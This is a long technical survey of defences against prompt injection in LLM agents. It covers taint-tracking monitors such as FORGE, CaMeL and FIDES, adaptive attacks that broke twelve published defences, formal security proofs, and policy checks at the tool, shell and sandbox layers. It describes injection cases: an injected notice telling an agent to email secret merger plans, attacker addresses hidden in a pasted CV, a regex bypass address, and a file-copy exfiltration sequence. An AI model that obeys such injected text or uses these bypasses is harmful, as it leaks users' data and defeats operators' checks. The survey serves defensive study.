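Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is an untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. The rule for secrets works the same way. Both definitions are recursive, so a label passes along a chain of dependencies of any length, even across several agents. If one agent summarises untrusted notes and another acts on the summary, the second agent's action is tainted.

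For the email e6, the engine first derives that e3 is tainted and e5 contains a secret. The email depends on both, so it is tainted and carries a secret too. It is also going outside the company, so all three conditions of the last rule hold and FORGE blocks it. Datalog always finishes on a finite set of facts and gives a single result, so the monitor cannot get stuck on a decision.

FORGE's instrumentation intercepts the proposed call and holds it. The monitor then collects facts about the call and its arguments, the authenticated user and their roles, and the events that the call depends on. Information about events arrives in a separate stream, so the monitor waits until the rule engine has received everything the call depends on. Otherwise FORGE might approve a fast agent's email before the engine had received the information that the notes were untrusted. A `Deny` overrides any `Allow`,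 and if the rules derive neither, a preset default applies. When FORGE blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else.

The rule and CaMeL's reader policy allow and block different emails. If Bob is a colleague, the rule never applies, because an email to him is not an external send. An attacker who changes the file name can then get the payroll sent to him. If Bob works for a client and the proposal is marked sensitive, FORGE blocks the email even when the notes are genuine, because they are still untrusted input.

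The user could not solve this by typing in Bob's address and the file name and using the notes only for a covering message, because the email would still depend on the notes and the rule applies to the event as a whole. CaMeL could allow this email under a policy that requires a trusted recipient and file, because separate labels would show that both came from the user.

### What FORGE's guarantee depends on

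FORGE guarantees that if the policy derives a denial for an action, the action does not run. This holds under two conditions.

Complete mediation, which Anderson also required, means that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it has an effect. To do this, it wraps the functions that agent frameworks use to call tools, as well as common Python libraries for web requests. A program that opens a raw network connection bypasses these wrappers, so the guarantee does not cover it.

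Faithful observation means that the facts given to the policy correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the people involved. An unnecessary arrow in the graph can only cause FORGE to block too much, at least with a rule like the one above. A missing arrow can hide that untrusted notes influenced an email, and FORGE may then allow the email. This can happen when a function starts several tasks at once and they send messages before FORGE has recorded them.

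A guardrail can enforce a $100 limit on transfers by reading the amount from the call. To enforce a rule about taint, it also needs an accurate history of everything that led to the call, so the software that records this history becomes part of the trusted base.

The guarantee also depends on the quality of the policy. A Datalog rule can call outside functions, including a language model used to check whether a text reveals private information. FORGE will reliably enforce the function's answer even if it is wrong.

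### A trial with classified files

Palumbo and colleagues tested the rule on an agent running GPT-4.1-mini, with access to email and to files marked from unclassified to top secret. In the attack, the user asked for a summary of a company's conflicts of interest. The relevant file contained an injected instruction, disguised as an official notice, to send secret merger plans to an outside address. In the legitimate task, the agent summarised an internal quarterly report and emailed the summary to a colleague.

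An agent with a prompt instruction not to leak data sent the merger plans in all five attack runs. With the FORGE rule, the agent still obeyed the injected message and tried to send the plans six times across five runs, but FORGE blocked every attempt. The agent completed the legitimate task in all five of those runs.

Two other configurations used a military-style policy based on clearances instead of taint. The agent could not read files above its clearance or write to anyone with a lower clearance. Both configurations also stopped all the attacks. When the agent had only secret clearance, the top-secret plans never appeared in its file listings, so it never read them. It still tried twice to email an outside address, and the policy blocked both emails.

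The trial does not show how often the taint rule would interfere with legitimate emails. The rule applies only to outside recipients, and the trial's legitimate email went to a colleague. A fairer test would include a client who should receive a sensitive file.

Enforcement also made runs slower. Runs averaged 5.3 seconds with the prompt alone, about 7.6 to 7.9 seconds with the clearance policies, and 11.1 seconds with the taint rule. Much of the added time probably came from the agent trying again after a refusal. In separate customer-service tests, the check itself took a median of less than a millisecond.

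### When labels spread too far

If an agent reads one untrusted email among fifty trusted documents, it generates its next message from all fifty-one. The email may have had no effect on the message, but the monitor cannot determine this, so Denning's rule labels the message untrusted. The message then becomes part of the context, and everything the agent generates afterwards is labelled untrusted too. This problem is called over-tainting. Labels spread to data and actions that no attacker has influenced, and the policy blocks legitimate work.

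Costa and colleagues measured how these rules affect task completion on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. An ordinary agent with no policy completed 84% of tasks, averaged over the four suites. When they added labels and policies but left untrusted results in the context, the average fell to 42%, and the Slack suite fell from 93.3% to 20%. Hiding untrusted results in variables, as FIDES does, raised the overall average to 50%.

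Most of FIDES's remaining loss did not come from its policies. Even with the policies off, it averaged only 61%, partly because GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the variables better, and FIDES's lead over the version without variables grew from 8 points to 16. Better models may therefore recover some of the lost utility, but not all of it, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and a policy against obeying untrusted text has to block those tasks.

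FIDES can also let a small amount of untrusted information reach the planner. If the planner needs to know whether an email contains a meeting request, the quarantined model can return only yes or no, and the label records that the answer is a single bit. A policy may then let the planner act on the answer. Jacob and colleagues use the same idea when they let numbers and fixed choices through. In both designs, an attacker can still make the answer false.

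Costa and colleagues cite another approach, by Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the messages that influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. If the untrusted email is not among them, the new response doesn't need the email's label.

The user can also endorse data, which lets the agent read it and keep its authority. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten tasks, each of which needs a trusted call. Endorsing the email replaces ten approvals with one, but a user who overlooks an injected task in the email authorises that task too.

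FORGE's AgentDojo policy instead checks each action and its arguments. An agent that has read untrusted text may still send a message if every recipient appears in the user's request or on the operator's list of known destinations. The user must also have asked for the kind of effect the action has, such as a deletion or a cancellation. The specific target must usually come from the user or the operator's records.

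The user may identify the target only indirectly, for example by asking the agent to delete the largest file. The policy then finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the file the agent is trying to delete. If the agent lists the files again after the deletion, the next file will be the largest, so the policy also refuses a deletion if any listing in the agent's history has a different largest file.

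Palumbo and colleagues tested this policy with GPT-4o on 97 legitimate tasks and 949 attacks, running each five times. They compared it with FIDES's stricter policy, which blocks consequential actions once untrusted text enters the context. In the main comparison, every agent also received the user's request again after each batch of tool results, a simple defence that reminds the model of its task.

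| Defence | Attack success | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request alone | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.93 s |
| With FIDES's policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.18 s |
| With FORGE's argument-level policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.70 s |

Checking individual arguments nearly doubled utility compared with the stricter policy, with a similar attack success rate, but utility was still 21 points lower than with the repeated request alone. Palumbo and colleagues got the 33.2% by enforcing FIDES's policy on AgentDojo's built-in agent, apparently without the hidden variables that FIDES uses to limit over-tainting, so it is not a result for FIDES as a whole.

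FORGE's policy increased the mean time by about 30%, but the median by only about 6%. A minority of runs probably became much longer, since the model often does more work after a refused call.

Most of the remaining attack successes came from how AgentDojo scores attacks. For one Slack attack, AgentDojo counted attempted calls as successes even when FORGE had blocked them all. Excluding those cases reduces the attack success rate to 0.2% with FORGE's policy and 0.3% with FIDES's. In all the other cases, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE did not check because it was not a tool call.

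Allowing a tainted agent to act can also let through attacks that resemble the user's request. Without the repeated request, three attacks got the agent to book an expensive hotel for the dates the user had requested. The policy did not check the user's price limit.

Bob's errand would still be difficult under this policy. His address is in the notes, not the user's request, so the agent could email him only if he were on the operator's list. If he were, the recipient rule would not stop an attacker from having the payroll sent to him, because it does not check the email's contents.

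### Who assigns the first labels

Before a system can combine labels, someone has to decide, for every tool, which results are trusted and who may read them. FORGE's trial labelled files as untrusted based on their location. If a stranger can add a file to a folder that the policy treats as trusted, the file will get the wrong label and FORGE will apply its rules using that label.

Different parts of a message can need different labels. Costa and colleagues note that a mail server can authenticate a sender's address, but anyone may have written the body. When they tested FIDES on AgentDojo, they labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so none of those attacks could arrive through a trusted field. The test is good for checking whether FIDES enforces its labels, but it does not show how well a company would choose labels without knowing where attacks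 will come from.

Narisetty and colleagues count this first assignment as part of the trusted base. They point out that nearly every system is built on the assumption that whatever the user types is trusted. But a recruiter who asks an agent about a CV might paste its text into the request, and any instructions hidden in the CV would then carry the user's label.

When this happens, the monitor in each system described here may work as designed and still allow the attack. CaMeL's planning model reads the request before writing its program, so the hidden text can influence the plan. FIDES labels user messages as trusted by default, so its planner is still allowed to take consequential actions. FORGE's AgentDojo policy accepts recipients that appear in the user's request, so an attacker's address in the CV would count as one the user had chosen.

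Tallam and Miller suggest a separate label for files that users upload. A policy could then keep data from those files out of irreversible actions, such as external emails, unless an authorised person makes an exception. The recruiter's agent could still assess an uploaded CV, but could not email an address it found there. An interface could label pasted text in the same way if it recorded which parts of a request the user had pasted. However, users also paste their own instructions, and the agent would not act on these until the user endorsed them.

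## How a policy guarantee differs from a catch rate

A monitor that lets through an attack hidden in a pasted CV is still applying its rules correctly. A filter that scans the CV may miss the same attack because the wording is unlike anything in its training data, an error its builders expect at some rate.

### Two different claims

The builder of a filter claims that it recognises a given share of the attacks drawn from some set. If D is the set and r is the share, the claim is:

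```
P(filter flags x | x is an attack drawn from D) = r
```

The filter's catch rate, r, is the share of attacks from D that it catches. The rate has no meaning without D, because nobody can list every possible attack or know which ones attackers will write next. In practice, D is usually a collection of attacks researchers have already seen. The builder also has to state how often the filter flags harmless text, since a filter that flags everything catches every attack.

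The builder of a policy check claims that no action outside a stated set will execute, whatever the model does, provided the trusted base works. If A is the set of allowed actions, the claim is:

```
for every behaviour of the model and every action a:
    a executes  ⇒  a ∈ A
```

Whether an action belongs to A may depend on facts such as who the user is and what the agent has done so far. The trusted base is every component that must work correctly for the claim to hold, including the checking code, the software that sends every action through it, and the sources of any facts and labels it uses.

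Under the policy for Bob's document, an email to an outside address cannot leave without the user's approval, however the attacker worded the entry in the meeting notes. Unlike a catch rate, this guarantee is not a probability measured over a set of attacks. But it covers only actions outside the allowed set A. Sending the payroll to Bob is inside A, so the check always allows it. A filter might stop that attack if the planted text looks suspicious.

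A filter and a policy check can have the same attack success rate on a benchmark, but they differ more clearly when the attacker can keep trying.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

One example is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and has since replaced. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's results on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. A single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. With p = 0.047, the formula predicts success rates of 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%.

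Narisetty and colleagues attribute these figures to tests in coding environments with an adaptive attack tool, but Anthropic's system card for the model gives different figures for those tests. The figures for 1, 10 and 100 attempts come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Thousands of expert testers had refined attacks against leading models in a public arena, and Gray Swan selected those that worked on several models. The 4.7% therefore comes from unusually strong attacks, but not from an attacker who had studied Opus 4.5 in particular.

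The formula overestimates the later figures because the attempts are correlated. Some combinations of task and attack goal are harder than others, and an attacker who has failed ten times is probably facing a hard one. Suppose that attacks never work in 37% of scenarios, and that each attempt has a 7.5% chance in the other 63%. The average for a single attempt is still 4.7%, but after k attempts the rate is

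0.63 × (1 − (1 − 0.075)^k)

This mixture gives 34% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100, very close to the measurements. Other mixtures would fit too, and some of the 37% may be scenarios where an attacker needs more than 100 attempts. Other companies' models showed the same pattern. Bathgate reported in *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* that the rate rose from 12.6% to 87.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 12.5% to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro. If attempts were independent, both rates would be above 99.9% after 100 attempts.

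Narisetty and colleagues conclude that a defence of this kind "reduces incidents; it does not bound them". The measured curve may level off below 100%, but nobody can guarantee at what level. In the mixture above, an attacker who picks a vulnerable scenario is almost certain to succeed within 100 attempts.

An attacker can also target many agents at once. Anthropic's card notes that one malicious text on a public page can reach any agent that processes the page. If 10,000 agents read it and 4.7% obey the injected text, 470 act for the attacker.

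If the trusted base works, p is zero for an action outside A, and the formula gives zero for any number of attempts. Suppose, though, that there is a 5% chance that the checking code contains a mistake an attacker can use. A hundred attempts may help the attacker find the mistake, but they cannot raise the chance of success above 5%, because the mistake is either there or not. If it is there, the attack works every time, against every company that runs the same code in the same way.

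### Reading the figures in system cards

Anthropic also tested Opus 4.5 with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that uses earlier results to improve its attacks. These were the results without additional safeguards. "Extended thinking" means the model could reason at length before acting.

| Test of Opus 4.5 | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Coding, standard | 0.7% | 17.5% |
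| Computer use, extended thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use, standard | 0.71% | 28.6% |

Anthropic wrote that the model with extended thinking had "fully saturated" the computer-use test, and said it would develop stronger attacks. That model's attack success rate of zero did not predict the next model's result. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Opus 4.6 with extended thinking in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a coding environment, the same model's rate was zero even after 200 attempts. The newer model may have been weaker at computer use, or Anthropic may have strengthened the attacks as planned.

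The zero probably also came from a very small test. In both cards, all the 200-attempt figures for computer use are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that each test had 14 scenarios. Even if attackers could break 19% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 14 would include no breakable ones about one time in twenty.

Later models did better on larger tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios against Opus 5, whose card Anthropic published in July 2026. In a general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. That is clear progress, but the size of the improvement over Opus 4.5 is uncertain, because results after 15 attempts on one test are not comparable with results after 100 on another. By the same reasoning as for the 14 scenarios,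 zero successes in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. That limit assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will do, but attackers look for scenarios that the testers missed.

It also matters whether a percentage counts attempts or targets. In its browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4% of attempts succeeded with improved safeguards, compared with 8.0% for the model alone. Each result came from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% corresponds to between 30 and 45 successes. Those could all have come from one weak environment or from dozens, so the percentage does not show how many environments a persistent attacker would eventually break.

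### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

A filter's catch rate can fall sharply when the attacker knows about the filter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested this on twelve published defences whose originally reported attack success rates were mostly near zero.

Most developers had tested their defences on a fixed collection of attacks, or with automated methods that ignored how the defence worked. But an attacker can study a defence before attacking it. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences this way, with success rates above 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the literature up to October 2025. Of 37 papers on attacks, 14 used automated optimisation, while researchers still evaluated defences mainly against hand-written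 templates.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work. All the attacks repeat a cycle of proposing texts, scoring the results, keeping the most promising candidates and revising them. One method uses the model's internal calculations, one trains another language model to write attacks, and one has a language model vary earlier attempts. People can also go through the cycle themselves, and more than 500 did so in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

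| Kind of defence | How it works | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Wording or markers steer the model towards the intended task | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; up to 98% for RPO |
| Training | The model learns from examples of attacks | 96% for MetaSecAlign; 100% for Circuit Breakers; success in every tested case for StruQ |
| Filtering | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% for PIGuard |
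| Secret knowledge | A hidden test reveals whether text has changed the model's behaviour | 95% for MELON when the attacker knew its design; bypassed in every case for Data Sentinel |

These percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks differed and the attackers could make many attempts at each case. They do show how little the original tests had established. With AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% for the prompting defences. Palumbo and colleagues also used fixed attacks when they measured 14.1% for Prompt Sandwiching, the repeated-request defence, so their figure does not estimate how often an adaptive attacker would succeed.

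Many of the successful texts were hard to filter because they looked like ordinary workplace instructions, with no obvious sign of an attempt to override the user. A filter could flag them only by also flagging many more harmless messages. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either.

The people in the competition defeated every challenge without knowing which defences were in place, if any. They could, however, watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which an attacker on the open web usually cannot. The automated attacker arguably had unusual help too, because it received each filter's confidence score after every attempt. On a selection of the same scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants together succeeded in all of them.

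Nasr and colleagues also gave attackers plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, rather than how much computation it took to break. Cryptography also relies on how much computation an attack needs, but that amount is beyond the reach of current technology. Nasr and colleagues do not consider a day on a GPU cluster a comparable barrier. For an operator whose agent guards nothing valuable, that barrier may still be enough to deter attackers.

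Ten of the twelve defences were meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model produce harmful content. None of the twelve was a policy check on tool calls or a form of architectural separation. Five of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL, but the study did not include it.

The results therefore do not show whether policy checks withstand adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues stress that developers have tested these systems mostly on fixed attacks too, and their own adaptive test of Progent is small and preliminary. But misleading the model is not enough to get past a policy check, because the resulting action must also be in A.

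### Checks that are hard to classify

Policy checks are usually ordinary code, while filters often contain a learned model. But a deterministic check, one that always gives the same answer to the same input, can still be a filter.

A keyword blocklist is deterministic, but it is still a filter. Its builder can guarantee that no text containing the listed phrases reaches the model. However, the blocklist is meant to keep out text that would mislead the model, and an attacker can write such text without those phrases.

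A language model that judges each action is also a filter, even if every action has to pass it. The builder can guarantee that the judge examines each call, but nobody can list in advance which calls it will approve. Always using the judge's most probable answer would make it deterministic, but an attacker could then reuse any input that gets past it. Narisetty and colleagues note that a model used as a guard is itself open to injection. Showing the judge only the proposed call reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the call may include the attacker's text, for example in the body of an email.

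MELON, one of the twelve defences, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tools' results. If both runs produce the same tool call, it flags the call as the result of an injected instruction. The comparison is exact, and MELON's developers called it a "provable defense", but it detects an injection only if the model obeys it in both runs. Nasr and colleagues found injections that the model obeyed only in the original run, so MELON missed them.

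A policy that calls a classifier can have both a guarantee and a catch rate. Compare these two rules for sending email:

```
allow if recipient is a colleague  AND  classifier finds no private data
allow if recipient is a colleague  OR   classifier finds no private data
```

Under the first rule, no email can go to an outsider, however badly the classifier performs, but whether private data reaches a colleague who should not have it depends on the catch rate. Under the second rule, a single wrong answer from the classifier can send private data outside the company. To find what a mixed policy guarantees, one can assume the classifier always gives the answer the attacker wants. Any action the policy still blocks is outside A.

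This also shows that not every part of a policy check has to be deterministic. The classifier in the first rule could produce random outputs without affecting the guarantee about outsiders.

A badly coded argument check is a failure in the policy's trusted base. If the pattern for company addresses lacks its final dollar sign, an attacker can get `bob@example.com.attacker.net` past the check every time. The code still enforces a definite set of addresses, but a larger one than the policy's writer intended. Adding the dollar sign blocks every address of that form. By contrast, adding a missed attack to a filter's training data gives little assurance that the filter will catch the next variation.

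A check gives a policy guarantee if someone can specify the allowed actions in advance and the check blocks all others without relying on a model's judgment. Bugs can make the guarantee false, but people can look for them by reading and testing the code.

### Objections to the guarantee

A guarantee only blocks actions that its policy forbids. A policy that allows every action satisfies the definition but protects nobody, and even a careful policy may allow the payroll to go to Bob. However, people can examine the allowed set before an attack, see that the agent could send the payroll to Bob, and decide whether to accept the risk. A filter's catch rate doesn't show which attacks it will miss. The policy's advantage depends on somebody reading and understanding it, which becomes harder as rules accumulate.

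Zero successful attacks on a benchmark does not prove that a policy check is secure, either. No attack succeeded in 588 banking runs against CaMeL with its policies on, but the guarantee rests on how the interpreter works, not on that result. Tests can reveal a mistake in the trusted base, and each run that reveals none makes it less likely that a common mistake exists, but tests can easily miss a rare one. For example, the pattern without its dollar sign would get a perfect score on a benchmark whose attackers never use a misleading address.

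Nasr and colleagues make the same point about experiments in general, which can fail to break a defence but cannot prove it robust. For a policy check, developers can also verify the code and the route that actions take through it. No comparable method exists for a filter meant to recognise every malicious text, because nobody has a precise definition of malicious text to verify it against.

Filters can also address harms that no rule over actions can express, such as the recommendation of the attacker's hotel in the tests of FORGE. A rule cannot easily define a dishonest recommendation, but a filter that reads the answer has some chance of noticing one. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. An operator can add a filter without weakening the policy guarantee, provided the filter can only block actions and cannot approve any that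 the policy would refuse.

### What machine-checked definitions establish

The policy guarantee covers which actions run, but users often care more about what an attacker learns. Dongol formally defines the requirement that an injection reveal nothing extra, and proves results about it in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof.

The definition compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of possible values of the user's data that the attacker can tell apart. The agent is relatively secure if

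leaks(agent) ⊆ leaks(reference agent)

Suppose a user lets an agent send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker injects an instruction to send the calendar, and the agent obeys. The attacker learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed, so the agent is relatively secure against this injection. If another injection makes the agent add a private reset code, the agent fails, because the reference agent never sends the code.

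Dongol's main result is that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, a monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. The proof holds whichever text the model obeys. It assumes that each injection causes only one tool call, and that the moment when the model obeys does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. It also assumes that the attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.

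Three variants of one agent show why the monitor has to act before the agent reads an attacker's email. If the agent reads the email and then a secret before giving up its email tool, an injected call can send the secret while the tool is still available. If it gives up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, an injected call can still send private data that was in the agent's memory from the start. Of the three, only giving up the tool before reading the email prevents both leaks.

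An agent that has to reply to the email cannot do so under this monitor. This does not count against the monitor under the definition, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and also loses the tool. A monitor that blocks every call meets the definition of relative security for the same reason, so developers still have to measure utility separately.

Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 small agents with different defences, in about 31,600 lines of Isabelle code. A refutation gives two values of the user's data and a sequence of events that lets the attacker tell them apart, and a developer can turn this example into a test. The verdicts depend on what an injection can do. Revoking tools stops a single injected call, but an injection that can change the plan's stored values may leak data without making a call, by overwriting a variable that the plan later sends.

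The definitions do not cover attacks that make an agent take an action, such as deleting files, without revealing anything. They also exclude multi-agent systems and tools whose replies the attacker can choose after seeing the agent's query, such as a search engine the attacker runs. The theory does not apply to agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan for the reference agent to follow. For agents with a fixed plan, the theorems apply only if the real software meets seven assumptions. One of these is that a trusted interpreter runs the plan, so that the model cannot skip or alter its steps.

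## Where the check sits: tool calls, shells and networks

Most agents in use call tools, run shell commands and load web pages as they go, without a trusted interpreter running a fixed plan. Each action passes through several layers of software before it takes effect. A developer can put the policy check at any of these layers, but a rule can only refer to information available at its layer.

### One email at four layers

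Suppose the agent sends Bob his document. In the agent's framework, this is a call to `send_email` with a recipient and an attachment. If the email tool runs on a separate server, a proxy in front of that server receives the same call as a message. At the operating system level, a process reads a file and opens a connection. On the network, there is only an encrypted connection to the company's mail server, which looks the same whether the email is for Bob or an attacker.

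| Place of the check | What it can see | What it misses | Change to an existing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool dispatch in the agent's framework | Tool name, typed arguments, history of the run, provenance labels | What the tool's own code does; actions that avoid the dispatch code | A few lines of code |
| Proxy in front of tool servers | Tool name, typed arguments, the logged-in user | Built-in tools and direct connections; usually the model's context | A new address for its tools |
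| Operating system | Files, programs and connections that a process uses | The purpose of an action; what a remote service does with a request | None, but it must run in a sandbox |
| Network | Destination, and the contents if the proxy can decrypt them | Damage on the machine itself; misuse of permitted sites | Usually only network settings |

Progent and AgentSpec put the check in the framework, where it has access to the fullest record of the run. But the check usually shares a process with the agent's code, and it can't control a tool that has started running.

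### Proxies for named tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for finding and calling tools on a server. The server supplies a description of each tool and its arguments. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* notes that the protocol has no built-in step for evaluating a policy before a call runs. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit is designed to add one.

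Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a similar check as a commercial service. Its AgentCore Gateway sits between agents and remote tools and, once a customer attaches a policy, blocks every call that the policy does not allow. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security teams can change the rules without modifying the agent's code. The rules are in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. An example in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* governs discounts in an online shop. In simplified form, it is:

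```
permit ApplyBulkDiscount
  when    customer_tier == "Platinum"  and  orderQuantity >= 50
  unless  productTypes contains "limited_edition" or "seasonal_specials"
```

Such rules work well with named tools because a programmer has already decided what each tool can do. The quantity has its own field and is always a number, so the rule can compare it with 50 without interpreting any text.

In the `when` line, the customer's tier is more trustworthy than the quantity, because the tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, while the quantity comes from the model's call. An attacker could make the agent report 50 items for an order of five, and the rule would allow the discount. To prevent this, the discount tool would have to compare the reported quantity with the real order.

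If the policy would always refuse a tool, the gateway also leaves it off the list the model receives. AWS argues that a model cannot try to use a tool it has no information about. But an attacker's text could supply the tool's name, so each call still needs a check. AWS's gateway and the proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* both hide tools and check each call.

In *Runtime Policy Enforcement for MCP-Based LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhu and Li tested a check at the tool-call boundary that carries labels for trust and secrecy from one step to the next. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the check cut the attack success rate from 40% to 5%, while the best defence that only changed the prompt cut it to 35%. When they stopped carrying labels between steps, the share of harmful calls the check missed rose by 26.4 percentage points. The check also stopped 30% of harmless tasks, mostly because the agent had deliberately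 narrow permissions. They describe the results as evidence about the mechanism on a controlled benchmark and do not claim that it is ready for production.

A gateway can enforce policy only on the calls that pass through it. An agent that also has a shell, or a password for the tool server, may be able to contact the server directly. For complete mediation, the operator can configure the servers to accept connections only from the gateway and store their passwords in the gateway, where the agent can't read them.

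### Why shell commands resist rules

A shell tool usually takes a single text argument, and that text is a program. One line can read a file, change another and contact a website. It can also start a script whose contents don't appear in the command.

An agent can also achieve the same effect in many ways. It can copy the payroll file with `cp`, by redirecting the output of `cat`, or with two lines of Python. A rule against `cp payroll.xlsx` stops only the first. Parsing commands more carefully catches more of these variants, but it still cannot reliably predict what a script will do when it runs.

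*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for agents of this kind. The agent's only tool is the shell, and each turn it may run one Bash command, or several joined together, inside an isolated container. The benchmark has 40 tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, and 56 attacks, ranging from stealing credentials to quietly changing a project's settings.

In October 2026, they reported tests of two policy gates on this benchmark. Five models each attempted the same 200 attack-task pairs with no gate, with a version of Progent, and with a CaMeL-style gate.

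Nguyen and colleagues had to adapt both gates because INFUSE has no named tools. For Progent, they broke each command into the programs it starts and the places it writes or sends data to, then compared these with an allowlist based on the user's task. Their CaMeL-style gate keeps CaMeL's principle of fixing the policy from the user's request, so that untrusted text cannot change it later, but leaves out the interpreter and the quarantined model.

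| Model | Attack success: no gate | CaMeL-style | Progent | Utility: no gate | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded |

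Neither gate produced a measurable gain in security. In nine of the ten comparisons, the confidence intervals with and without the gate overlapped. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose attack success rate rose under Progent. That increase may be partly an artefact, since Nguyen and colleagues attribute the model's low rate in their main results to a cost limit that cut its runs short. The loss of utility is clearer, because three of the four models with utility figures completed far fewer tasks under Progent.

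Nguyen and colleagues limit these conclusions to their own shell-level adaptations of CaMeL and Progent. The scoring may also understate the gates' benefit. A language model judged each run from its record and was told to count it as compromised if the agent had even partially adopted the attacker's goal, so a run could count as compromised even when the gate blocked the harmful command. For the main results, the team also checked the container for actual damage, but they report only the model's figures for the two gates.

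Some of the attacks also need only the access that an ordinary coding task requires. One attack lowers the version number in a project's settings file, which a coding agent may have good reason to edit. As with the payroll, the attacker's action can be identical to the user's.

Agents with named tools resisted attacks better, though the reason is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two coding agents with structured tools, and 102 (22%) succeeded again. But some would probably have failed on a second attempt in the original setup too, and the products differ from that setup in more than their tools. GPT-4o mini also completed only 14% to 21% of the users' tasks in these runs, which gave it fewer chances to do harm.

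### Checking effects with a sandbox

To open a file or a network connection, a program normally has to make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel. The kernel can refuse the request however the agent wrote the command, so a check in the operating system does not have to interpret the command.

OpenShell, an open-source sandbox for agents, relies on this. NVIDIA, which develops it, documents four layers of protection:

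- Filesystem rules list the folders that the agent may read or write.
- Process rules block attempts to gain administrator rights and dangerous system calls.
- Network rules allow connections only to approved destinations.
- Credential rules give the agent a placeholder instead of a real password or key. OpenShell substitutes the real one only when a request goes to an authorised service.

According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, existing agents such as Claude Code and Codex run in the sandbox unmodified, and a log records every decision to allow or deny. If a user's private keys are outside the permitted folders, a script cannot read them, whatever language it is written in. But a rule about folders and a rule about websites do not together specify which files may go to which website.

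### Following data from one command to the next

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, illustrate this problem with an agent that may read a confidential inventory for local checks and may upload a status report to GitHub:

```
1  upload report.txt to api.github.com
2  copy servers.csv to report.txt
3  upload report.txt to api.github.com
```

Lines 1 and 3 are the same command, but line 3 leaks the inventory. Sistla and colleagues wrote policies for this example in existing systems' policy languages. Their OpenShell policy grants access to both folders and to GitHub, so it allows all three steps. Their Cedar policy allows both uploads of `report.txt` because Cedar evaluates each request separately. An operator could forbid all uploads in either system, but that would also block the harmless report.

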